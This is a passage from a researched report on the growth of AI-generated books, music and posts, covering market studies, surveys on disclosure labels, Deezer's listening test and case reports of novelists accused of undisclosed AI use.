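Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied e-books of every kind, including non-fiction. New releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel ran the AI detector Pangram on the 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books and counted a book as AI if Pangram did not classify its preview as fully human. The share of books counted as AI was close to zero until 2022, reached 30% during 2023 and passed 60% during 2025.

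This is far above the one-fifth that Chakrabarty and colleagues found, mainly because the two studies count different things. Reimers and Waldfogel include travel guides and computing manuals, the categories with the most AI text, along with books that hardly anybody buys. Someone browsing bestselling novels would see a much smaller share of books with AI text than someone picking at random from everything Amazon lists.

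The researchers did not have sales figures for these books, so they used the number of ratings each book receives, which tracks sales closely, and projected it to six years after release. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month. The AI books also had worse sales ranks and a lower average score, 4.22 stars compared with 4.46.

Most of this gap comes from who uses AI. Authors who published their first book after 2022 used it in more than 40% of their releases, while returning authors used it in about 10%. Among returning authors, those who had sold the least were the most likely to adopt it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The remaining gap shrank between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the models improved. The books they studied all date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap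 may be smaller still for novels written with late-2026 models.

The two studies have conflicting findings on harm to human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before chatbots have released more books since 2023, and that usage of human-written books held steady. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that human-written books earned less. Authors could be publishing more and earning less from each book, but steady usage is harder to reconcile with falling revenue. The results may differ because one study covers only fiction of the kind that chatbots write most easily, or because one counts ratings and the other counts dollars. Neither study tracks individual writers' total income, which would come closer to settling the question.

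### What a purchase reveals when nobody told the buyer

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay, was 0.4% higher in 2023, 3.3% higher in 2024 and 7.2% higher in 2025 than it would have been without AI books. The January 2026 version of their paper suggested that the eventual gain could be a quarter to a half. The current version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, calls the increase modest.

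Even the modest figure is based on the assumption that everyone who used a book wanted what they got. Suppose 100 readers each pay $4 for a novel that they value at $6, believing that a person wrote it. The calculation gives a gain of $200. If 30 of them would have valued it at only $3 had they known about the chatbot, the gain by their own informed standards is $110. Sales data don't show how many such readers there are. Kysar objects for this reason to judging disclosure rules by purchases that people made in ignorance.

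The sales show that some people want machine-made novels. Tens of thousands paid for the most successful one, presumably because they liked the blurb, the cover and the opening pages. Part of the appeal may be familiarity. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the share of a book's words that belong to rare phrases found in a handful of older books but nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web, such as "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". It was 45.0% for the 50 AI-heavy books with the highest revenue, 37.7% for the top 50 without AI text and 19.1% for award-winning literary fiction. Among the AI-heavy bestsellers, books with more of these phrases also earned more. These findings don't show that buyers accept a chatbot as the author, because the books weren't sold as a chatbot's work.

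Markets where buyers know which work is AI-made are more informative on that point. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an image marketplace before and after it began to accept AI images, which sellers had to label. According to Reimers and Waldfogel's summary, the variety of images grew while the output of non-AI images fell sharply, so the labels did not protect human image makers there. This may not hold for books, because a company that needs a picture for a brochure probably cares less about who made it than a reader of novels does.

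### "AI-generated" as a complaint and as an accusation

Some readers suspect that AI wrote a book even when nobody has told them so, and they say so in reviews. In February and March 2026, Dibia collected 863 reviews with one to three stars for 78 bestsellers in eight Amazon categories, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 score how strongly each review alleged that AI wrote the book. Thirty-eight reviews made that allegation, which is the 4.4% mentioned earlier. Among reviews of books about generative AI, 13 of 37 (35.1%) made it, and all 13 were about three titles. In every other category, including gardening and American history, the share was below 6%.

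These percentages describe the most visible criticism on Amazon. Dibia deliberately collected the harshest reviews and those that other shoppers had voted helpful, so 4.4% is not the share of all readers who had suspicions. Two of the 38 reviews did not mention AI. In one of them, from 2018, the reviewer speculated that the author hadn't written the book personally.

Reviewers who call a book "AI-generated" often mean only that it is thin or repetitive. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, yet a reviewer complained that one of them read as if it had been copied from ChatGPT. Seven of the 36 genuine accusations that a book was AI-generated offered no evidence. Dibia calls this ambient suspicion.

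In the other kind, which Dibia calls corroborated, several reviewers of the same book independently point to something that others can check. One reviewer of a herbal guide complained that its author didn't exist and that photographs showed the wrong plants. Buyers of a colouring book noticed odd details, such as leaves growing out of a character's head. Eight books drew at least two accusations, and reviewers of four of them cited evidence of how the book was made.

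A book's subject affects whether its critics blame AI. Among reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% for gardening, history and self-help. Books about AI may contain more AI text, or the topic may make readers think of AI as an explanation. Either way, a human who writes a shallow book about AI is at greater risk of being accused of using it than one who writes a shallow book about gardening. People made the opposite attribution for their favourite pictures, which they tended to credit to a human.

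Dibia found no sign that suspicion hurts sales. The 20 books with at least one accusation of AI use had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 in their categories, slightly better than the 7.0 for books with none. But the sample included only bestsellers, so any book that accusations had pushed off the list would be missing. The result therefore shows only that some books can remain bestsellers after being accused.

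### Uploads and streams on Deezer

The data series for music is longer because the French streaming service Deezer has checked its uploads since January 2025 with its own detector, which looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound. The table counts only fully AI-generated tracks. Its figures come from reports by MusicRadar, LexisNexis and Music Business Worldwide, and from three Deezer announcements, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

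| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | 18,000 | 18% |
| Late 2025 | over 50,000 | about a third |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at the peak |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

Growth seems to have slowed since June, though Deezer may only have repeated its summer figure in October. The company also says it detected 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. That is about 10 million more than the daily numbers add up to, perhaps because the detector also found tracks already in the catalogue.

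Few people listen to AI-made tracks. They account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and Deezer classed up to 85% of those streams as fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If that rate still holds, non-fraudulent streams of AI tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, an NPR report, explains that the fraud exploits the way Spotify, Apple Music and others pay royalties, which is from a common pool in proportion to streams. Someone who uploads thousands of songs and has bots play them takes money that would otherwise go to musicians with real audiences. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty to such a scheme with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. The fraud mainly harms other musicians, and it works whether or not any listener believes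 a person made the songs. Deezer says it withholds royalties for the fake streams it detects.

Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists and says this is why people seldom hear them, so their low share of streams doesn't show that listeners dislike them. It has also labelled albums that contain AI tracks since June 2025. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so it benefits when people think that AI music is a big problem and that Deezer has it under control.

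Newer data from people who had used other services suggest wider exposure. More than 53,000 people moved their music libraries to Deezer in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track, according to Deezer (2026). In a survey the company published with this figure, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained none. The two groups are different people, so the numbers don't show how many individuals were wrong, but many must have been.

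The 57% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. If every listener's library held 500 songs and AI tracks were spread among them at random, about one track in 590 would be enough for 57% of libraries to contain at least one. Many listeners have a little AI music, and few of them seem to know it. Some choose it knowingly. Michigan Public notes that Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, two acts open about using AI, have appeared on the Billboard charts.

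### Engagement with labelled posts on TikTok

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform began to require creators to disclose AI-generated content. The data cover 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says, a website that summarises marketing research. They show the fall in engagement mentioned earlier. TikTok users don't know that anyone is studying them, so they can't have been trying to please a researcher, as participants in label experiments may be.

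A before-and-after comparison can mislead, because TikTok might have shown labelled posts to fewer people, or creators might have changed what they posted once they had to disclose AI use. Carney and colleagues therefore added experiments in which they controlled the label, and it again reduced engagement.

In an earlier version of *Made with AI*, Carney and colleagues argued that viewers infer less effort when AI use is disclosed, which weakens the one-sided bond they feel with a creator. In the later version, they say that this inference is only part of the reason the bond weakens, and they rule out concerns about quality and a general dislike of AI. If the bond is what matters, sellers who trade on a personality, including an invented one, benefit most from not disclosing AI use.

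Other research on social media has mostly found similar results. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes studies at Copenhagen Business School in which people were less willing to like or share posts with AI labels, especially when the posts appealed to their emotions. But Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* reports a study of short videos in which disclosure raised engagement while lowering the perceived quality of the content. Engagement is an ambiguous measure, because angry comments about AI also count as engagement.

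### Cover letters that stopped meaning anything

Employers used to be able to judge applicants partly by how well they tailored their applications, because tailoring took time and the people who bothered tended to be better workers. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) tested what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where clients post jobs and freelancers apply with written proposals. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job, and found that clients were willing to pay noticeably more for workers with well-tailored proposals before chatbots became common, but not afterwards.

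Galdin and Silbert modeled this market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often than before chatbots, and those in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often. These simulated figures are less certain than the change in what clients would pay.

Good workers lose out even when every claim in the applicants' letters is true and clients know that chatbots write many of them. Clients can't tell which letters took time to write, so good workers who still write their own lose out too.

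## Surveys of what people say they want

Large majorities tell pollsters that they want to know when AI made a work. Sales figures can't show how many buyers would have refused a book if they had known that a chatbot wrote it. In the most quoted survey, run for Deezer from 6 to 10 October 2025, Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, with quotas to make each sample resemble the national population.

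Deezer reports that 80% of respondents agreed that fully AI-generated music should be clearly labeled. While 52% would keep it out of the main charts, 11% would have the charts treat it like other music. Among the 6,791 respondents who use streaming services, 73% want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music to them, and 45% would like to filter it out.

Seventy per cent think fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods, and 69% want it to earn lower payouts. Still, 66% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once, while 40% said they would skip one without listening. These shares total 106%, so at least 6% of users said both.

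### The three-song test

Deezer headlined its announcement with the claim that 97% of people can't tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music, and repeated it in April 2026. The figure comes from a listening test at the start of the survey. According to TechCentral.ie, each participant heard three pieces of rock, two AI-generated and one taken from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer didn't name the music generator in its announcement.

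O'Brien writes in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for The Verge, that participants had to say which of three tracks, if any, were completely AI-generated. Ipsos counted anyone who misjudged even one track as unable to tell the difference.

Someone who tosses a coin for each song has a one-in-eight chance of passing, so guessing this way would produce a failure rate of 87.5%. A listener who knows that exactly one song is human, and guesses which, passes one time in three. People with some skill would also often fail under this rule. The table shows how often different listeners would pass.

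| Listener | Share who would pass |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each song | 12.5% |
| Knows that exactly one song is human and guesses which | 33% |
| Judges each song correctly 80% of the time | 51% |
| Hears no difference, and calls any given song AI 19% of the time | 3% |

About 270 participants, or 3%, passed. If they had all guessed by tossing a coin, about 1,125 would have passed. That gap is far too large to be luck, so something must have pushed participants towards wrong answers.

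The simplest explanation, shown in the last row of the table, is that people were reluctant to call a song AI. To pass, they had to label two songs "AI" and one "human", so a listener who seldom says "AI" would almost always fail. The wording may have encouraged this reluctance. Anyone who assumed that only one of the songs was AI would have labelled one track "AI" and failed, however well they could hear the difference.

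O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person passed, and 43% of the group's individual answers were right. That is close to the roughly 40% that the reluctant listener in the table would get right, but 30 answers are too few to rule out random guessing. Several of the ten said that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and called it real.

The Independent describes a different test, in which people failed to pick out the human song. If that were right, 97% of participants would have chosen one of the two AI songs as the human one, compared with 67% if they had guessed. People who choose the wrong song that consistently can hear a difference, so the headline would be nearly the opposite of the truth. O'Brien's account is more credible because he had the tracks and the wording, and because it fits Deezer's statement that participants had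 to judge whether each track was fully AI-generated.

The 3% figure shows that listeners did badly on these three tracks, probably because they assumed that most music is human-made. It can't show what share of people can recognise AI music, because the test used only three songs, despite its large sample of nine thousand listeners, and a 1970 recording may have misled people in ways that a current one wouldn't. The readiness to assume a human maker still helps anyone passing off AI songs as human-made, and the LinkedIn users in the earlier experiment showed it too.

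The test may also have affected the rest of the survey. Seventy-one per cent of participants said the results surprised them, and 52% felt uncomfortable that they couldn't tell the difference. If they learned the results before answering the questions about labels, some of the 80% were reacting to having just failed the test.

### Wanting to know and being able to tell

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 US adults. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, video and text were made by AI or people. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could, and 53% had little or no confidence. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which makes its samples more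 reliable than online quota samples.

In the full results from Pew Research Center (2025), 46% of respondents answered the first question with "extremely important", the top of five options, and 6% chose one of the bottom two. Pew put both questions on one screen in random order and reversed the list of options for some respondents, so the layout can't explain much of this skew.

Their low confidence is roughly justified, since most people do little better than chance in experiments. But the 76% probably reflects concern about factual deception more than about who wrote a novel. Pew also asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Of these, 11% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is real, including deepfakes, and 4% mentioned harm to education, art or artists.

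Support for labels is also high in South Korea. *If it's AI, say it's AI* (Jin, 2026), a Korean news article, reports on a September 2026 survey by the research company Open Survey of 900 people who had used YouTube, Instagram or TikTok in the past month. In the survey, 85.6% saw a need to label AI-made content on social media. Support was similar across platforms, from 83.3% among TikTok users to 88.0% among YouTube users. These results don't show that Koreans care more about labels than Americans do, because the two surveys used different questions and sampled different kinds of people.

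People who want labels don't often report seeing them. In a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, an average of 24% of people across nine countries said they had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). The countries were Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, Britain and the United States (Reuters Institute, 2026, *Generative AI and News Report 2026*). The survey doesn't show whether the other 76% saw no AI content, saw it without a label, or missed the label.

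Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), a survey of six countries, describes a "comfort gap", in which people prefer journalists to lead the work and AI to help behind the scenes with tasks such as editing and translation. Respondents expected that if AI did more, news would become cheaper and faster but less trustworthy. The survey is one of the few to separate AI-assisted work from AI-generated work, a distinction the public evidently makes too.

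### How people expect to feel when they find out

Pew also asked Americans to imagine enjoying or relying on something and later learning that AI was involved. Coral Hart's readers would be in a similar position if they found out. About 2,500 people answered each question.

| What AI turned out to have done | Would think less of it or feel worse | No change | Would think more of it or feel better |
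|---|---|---|---|
| Created a song they really liked | 38% | 58% | 3% |
| Acted as a helpful customer service agent | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| Recommended a doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% | 13% |
| Made a painting they really liked | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| Written a news article they learned from | 56% | 36% | 7% |
| Written a local candidate's speech | 71% | 25% | 3% |

Reactions were mildest for the song and harshest for the speech, which voters use to judge the speaker. This fits the experiments on professional work, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in people more than trust in headlines.

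Pew didn't ask how much less the 38% would like the song, so the result may be less reassuring for sellers than it looks. If each of them marked the song down by 16%, the average rating would fall by about 6%, as in Raj's writing experiments. But some of them might stop listening altogether.

Like the label experiments, Pew's scenarios leave out the deception, since nobody in them claims that a person wrote the song. None of the scenarios is about a book.

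In Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 66% of adults under 30 said they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%. White adults (54%) were more likely than Hispanic (40%) or Black adults (34%) to say they would like the painting less.

The age gap in these surveys is the reverse of the one in label experiments, where De Rooij's meta-analysis found a stronger bias against AI art among older participants. Young people's attitudes may have hardened since those studies, which ended in September 2024. Alternatively, older people may not expect to object to AI art but do so when they see the label, while younger people may have learned that objecting is the respectable answer. No survey has compared the same people's stated views with their reactions to labels, so either explanation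 could be right.

### Whether attitudes are changing

Pew Research Center has asked Americans for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who are more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. It has barely changed since, and was again 52% in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

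The share of Americans who think they interact with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% in August 2024 to 36% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty for disclosing AI use to shrink as AI becomes ordinary, but growing familiarity hasn't reduced Americans' general concern about AI so far. The question about general concern is too broad to show whether people mind more or less about who made a song. Pew's published results from the February 2026 survey don't repeat the questions on telling AI work from human work, so those have no trend yet.

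For music, the best evidence of a trend comes from Luminate, an entertainment data company. Luminate subtracts the share of people who are uncomfortable with AI in music from the share who are comfortable. Michigan Public reports that this figure fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. About a third of people were indifferent. If that was true in both months and everyone else took a side, the uncomfortable share rose from about 40% to 43% and the comfortable share fell from 27% to 23%, a change that would need only three or four people in every hundred to switch sides.

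The seven-point fall is small. The report gives no sample size, but if each round surveyed 1,000 different people, a fall of that size would be at the edge of what chance can produce. But the fall was especially large among the youngest listeners, which agrees with the age gap in Pew's survey. People disliked fully AI-generated songs more than partial AI use, and were most negative about new songs in the style of an existing artist. Luminate didn't ask why opinions had changed, but its analyst Audrey Schomer suggested campaigns by musicians, worries about jobs, and fatigue with AI as reasons.

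### Why the majorities are so large

Respondents give up nothing by supporting a label. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, and the 80% in Deezer's survey is the share who agreed with one. A question that mentioned a drawback, such as a more expensive subscription or the occasional false label on a human musician's album, would probably get less support. Support was much lower, at 52%, for keeping AI songs out of the main charts, which would clearly put someone at a disadvantage.

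The surveys also leave "made by AI" vague in different ways. Pew contrasted things AI made with things people made, which leaves out work made by both, such as a novel that a person outlined and a chatbot drafted. YouGov's *How confident are you that you can tell when an ad was* (2026) asks Americans about ads "created using AI", which could include a photograph whose sky was retouched with AI. Deezer asked more clearly about music that was 100% AI-generated, but its questions can't show whether listeners want labels on songs with an AI backing track. In the Korean survey, 54.7% wanted AI advertisements and reviews to state clearly that AI was used, and 37.8% wanted them to specify which parts.

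In the same survey, 85.6% wanted labels, but only 33.8% said they feel deceived when nobody discloses the AI use. The smaller figure matters more for deciding whether leaving out a label misleads people. As the legal section explained, the FTC would need evidence that buyers take a name on a cover to mean that a person wrote the book. These surveys measure what buyers would like sellers to tell them, but not what buyers assume when sellers tell them nothing.

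People also predict their own behaviour poorly. *Poll finds AI labels can undercut trust in advertising* (2026) reports a Harris poll in which 73% expected to trust an advertisement less if they thought AI had made it. But they have to suspect that first, and in Alexander's test even people hostile to AI art often chose an AI-made favourite and credited it to a human. The 40% who would skip an AI song can skip only the ones they recognise. In Deezer's survey, 58% of streaming users believed their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and another 25% weren't sure. A year later, most people who moved their libraries to Deezer already had at least one AI track in them.

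People may abandon their stated principles even sooner when they are the ones who have to disclose. Cawley (2026), in *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*, reports that half of adults would publish such work without saying so, although they think others should disclose it. The survey seems to come from an AI vendor, Use.AI, so the exact share deserves little weight. The inconsistency is still believable, because people who disclose AI use lose trust immediately, while the benefit of an honest market goes mostly to others.

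## Case reports of disputed books, bands and pictures

People who hide their use of AI usually attract public notice only when somebody doubts them, so press reports can't show how common the practice is. Chakrabarty's sample of self-published novels included about 2,900 with substantial AI text and no label, and hardly any of them became a scandal. Reporters also care more about prizes and seven-figure deals than about cheap romances, and they seldom write about suspicions that somebody quietly cleared up. But the reports show what publishers do when they can't tell whether an accusation is true, and what an accused writer can offer in reply.

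### A band and a freelancer who did not exist

In June 2025, two albums of mellow 1970s-style rock appeared on Spotify by a band called The Velvet Sundown, whose page named four members. Listeners found no concerts, interviews or personal accounts for them, and thought the band's photographs looked AI-made. Deezer's detector flagged the songs. An account on X that claimed to speak for the band dismissed the theory that the band was AI-generated as baseless. The man behind the account, who called himself Andrew Frelon, then told Rolling Stone that the band had used the music generator Suno. He soon admitted that he had no connection with the band and had hoaxed the press.

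In early July the band's real makers, who stayed anonymous, rewrote its Spotify biography to describe a "synthetic music project" that people directed and AI helped to compose and sing. By then it had a million monthly listeners, according to DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025). News coverage had probably drawn many of them, so the figure doesn't show that a million people believed the band was real. Before the change, the makers had presented four invented musicians as the band and stayed silent, and the loudest denials had come from an impostor.

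The journalist "Margaux Blanchard" was also an invention. In spring 2025 someone using that name sold articles to several publications, including Wired and Business Insider. Wired's article was about couples who marry inside the video game Minecraft. According to the magazine, its staff became suspicious when the writer couldn't supply the details its payment system needed. An editor ran the text through two automated detectors, and both classified it as probably human-written. The staff then examined the story's details more closely, decided that it was an AI fabrication and retracted it. Wired admitted that the article had not been properly fact-checked.

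The wider case became public in August, after Blanchard offered the magazine Dispatch a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on staged death scenes. The editor, Jacob Furedi, could find no such town and told the trade publication Press Gazette, which reported that at least six publications had removed Blanchard's articles. Nobody is known to have given Blanchard's side.

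Readers of these articles were wrong about the facts as well as the author, like the house buyer with the chatbot's survey. The false facts made the case easier to settle, because an editor can check whether a town exists. A novel has no similar facts to check. Listeners exposed the band partly by searching for its members, but readers don't expect a romance author who uses a pen name to have given concerts or interviews.

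### *Shy Girl*

In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a young woman whose captor makes her live as his pet. The Washington Times (2026) reports that it earned good early reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads before many readers began to suspect AI use. Hachette, one of the largest publishers, bought the rights, released the book in Britain in autumn 2025 and planned a US edition for 19 May 2026.

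Readers and other authors questioned the book for months, according to Jezebel's *The Book Publishing World Is Discovering That AI Is Already Inside*. In March 2026 the New York Times showed Hachette evidence that Ballard had relied heavily on AI. The next day Hachette cancelled the US edition and said it would discontinue the British one (Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026)). Hachette attributed the decision to a thorough review, which may have started before the newspaper called, but the timing suggests the call at least hurried it.

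The maker of the AI detector Pangram estimated that about 78% of the text was AI-generated, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED article. Ballard denies writing the book with AI. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, she says that an acquaintance who edited the self-published version used it and that she is pursuing legal action.

Ballard's account accepts that AI changed the text. The dispute is about who used it and how much of the book was hers to begin with. The 78% score can't settle this, because very heavy editing with a chatbot could also produce it. Comparing the file Ballard sent to her editor with the one that came back would give much better evidence for or against her.

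Simon & Schuster reacted differently when similar evidence appeared against one of its books. On 27 July 2026 the Atlantic published an article arguing that *Daggermouth*, a bestselling dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe, showed signs of AI use. It cited research by Chakrabarty, who had run the book through Pangram. Wolfe denies the allegation. Warner reports in *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI—and It Shows* that the hardcover came out the next day and that Simon & Schuster was by all accounts standing by the author. The publishers may have acted differently less because of the evidence than because Hachette could cancel an unpublished US edition, while Simon & Schuster would have had to recall a bestseller.

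### Jerry Falade's debut

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, wrote a crime thriller called *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Fourteen publishers bid for it in July 2026, and Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won with a two-book deal worth about $2.4 million. Rumours of AI use followed. On 29 July his agency, Europa Content, wrote to the publishers that had bought the book, and Falade lost his agent and the deal.

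According to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), an editor accused Falade of using AI to write parts of the novel. The agency did not make that accusation. The fullest account of the agency's reasons is on a blog, SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, said the agency had asked Falade about AI during submission and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. Gerald also said it had never run a detector on the manuscript because Falade's explanation had seemed clear and credible.

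Falade denies that AI wrote the book. He says the story, characters and voice are his, and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages to prove it. He acknowledges using an open-source model on his own computer for research, including the chemistry of disposing of bodies. That would make the book AI-assisted at most, and a writer could easily describe such use differently on different days. But the agency had only his word to rely on, so a change in his account was bound to worry it.

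People outside the deal ran the detector tests. Some trade publications said they had put the manuscript through Pangram. Falade says that a journalist also submitted it to detection software without his consent, and that the report listed 46 em dashes and 18 "not X, but Y" sentences. The em dash count would be stronger evidence of AI writing if the report covered only one chapter. Over a whole novel of 80,000 words, it would be about one em dash every 1,700 words, which would be sparing for a human novelist.

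Falade complained that rumours had started just as success was near, and that "no one asked me anything" (SmarterArticles). This is hard to reconcile with Gerald's statement that the agency vetted the book with him, unless Falade meant that nobody asked him after the rumours began.

### Thélyson Orélien and the Prix Goncourt

The Haitian-born Quebec writer Thélyson Orélien says he began his first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"), in 2017, according to a timeline in *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026). Boréal published it in Quebec and Grasset in France. In late summer 2026 it was a bestseller and won the Fnac bookshop chain's prize for best novel, and publishers were preparing translations for more than 20 countries.

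In September an X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly, "Squeal on your Claude") said that, according to the AI detector Pangram, excerpts from Thélyson Orélien's novel were "almost entirely" the work of AI. *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA* (Bock, 2026) describes how journalists then ran their own tests on his prose and found old plagiarism. On 25 September the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its selection for the Prix Goncourt. RTL's *Un roman écrit avec l'IA ?* (2026) presented the removal as a precaution to protect the prize's standing.

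Orélien denied using AI in the novel and said he had drafted it in 2019. He admitted to plagiarising passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece (Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid* (2026)). The plagiarism is a reason to trust his word less, but it can't show that a chatbot wrote the novel, since he copied those passages from people about ten years before ChatGPT.

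A file that verifiably dated from 2019 would have nearly settled the argument in the novelist's favour, because no model of that time could write a publishable French novel. He started to compile evidence of his authorship but gave up, as Boréal confirmed in mid-October (Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026)). One would expect a writer without such a file to give up, but a writer who was exhausted or had a cautious lawyer might do the same.

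Boréal took longer than the jury to decide. On 14 October it was still selling the book. A week later it said that an outside analysis had found "traces of AI tags in the metadata" of some drafts (metadata is hidden information that software stores with a file) (The Straits Times, *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel*, 2026). Boréal ended its relationship with Orelien and said it would not reprint the novel. He did not respond to a request for comment from the Canadian Press (Glorieux-Stryckman, *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author*, 2026).

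This is the strongest finding against any of the accused novelists because it concerns the working files rather than the style of the finished text. It is still narrower than typical headlines such as Reuters' *Canadian publisher says Thelyson Orelien used AI to write award-winning book* (2026). Boréal couldn't establish how AI had been used, and said there might never be a definitive answer (Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026)). Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, makes the same point about the tags, which a chatbot might leave whether it wrote whole chapters or only corrected the commas.

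Two days after Boréal's statement, the Académie's president, Philippe Claudel, defended the jury's decision on the radio. He said that everything had pointed the same way whichever detector was used, and he also cited the plagiarism (RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026)). Agreement between detectors is reassuring only if they make different mistakes, and detectors trained on similar texts may well make the same ones. The jury had also acted nearly four weeks before anyone announced the evidence from the files. It may have been right about the book, but its evidence in September was much weaker than Boréal's in October.

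In November Rowohlt cancelled its German edition, planned for spring 2027, citing undisclosed use of generative AI (Entangled Text).

### *Wild Horse Country*

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel is a love story set at a mustang sanctuary in Nevada. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe, withdrew it in November 2026 and explained why in a letter to colleagues. Jeff Sneider printed the letter in his newsletter, and Schmidt reposted it on Substack.

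O'Keefe had taken more precautions than Falade's agency. When she signed Mertens, she asked whether Mertens had used AI, and Mertens said she had not. The contract at O'Keefe's agency forbids AI beyond background research. O'Keefe also ran portions of the novel through detectors from Grammarly and Winston AI, and both classified them as human-written. Mertens gave her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans.

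Then, at nine in the morning, a British publisher told O'Keefe that Pangram had flagged the text. By the time she wrote to colleagues, apparently the same day, she had dropped Mertens "out of an abundance of caution" and begun to undo the deals already agreed. These reportedly included a two-book deal with the German publisher Ullstein. There were also offers from the Netherlands and Italy (Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026)).

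Mertens says she wrote the book herself and is taking legal advice. She told O'Keefe that she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but had not used a large language model for her prose. Grammarly can also rewrite sentences with generative AI, so a writer who accepts many of its suggestions could end up with some AI-written sentences without thinking of it as using AI. Nobody has shown that this happened with her novel. If it did, Amazon would class the novel as AI-assisted, while O'Keefe wrote that she couldn't represent any work that was "AI generated or enhanced".

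Mertens's eleven drafts would be stronger evidence if some dated from before late 2022, because a determined cheat could have a chatbot produce that many. Whether one flag should outweigh two passes depends on how often each detector errs, and O'Keefe gave no error rates in her letter. She called Pangram the more sophisticated tool and wrote that there was now "a significant question-mark" over the novel, but she never claimed to have established that AI wrote it.

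### Acting on doubt

The four novels differ in how much is known about AI's role. Ballard agrees that AI altered her text, and Boréal found traces of AI in Orélien's files. In the other two cases, the agents withdrew the book because they could no longer vouch for its origin.

SmarterArticles explains this through copyright. A publisher that pays millions for a novel is buying the exclusive right to sell it, but US law protects only the parts a person wrote. Suppose an editor believes there is a one-in-four chance that a chatbot wrote most of a $1.2 million novel. Dropping the book is sensible, because the publisher could lose the advance, its reputation and the ability to stop others from copying the book. But an editor who always drops books at those odds will reject a human writer three times in four.

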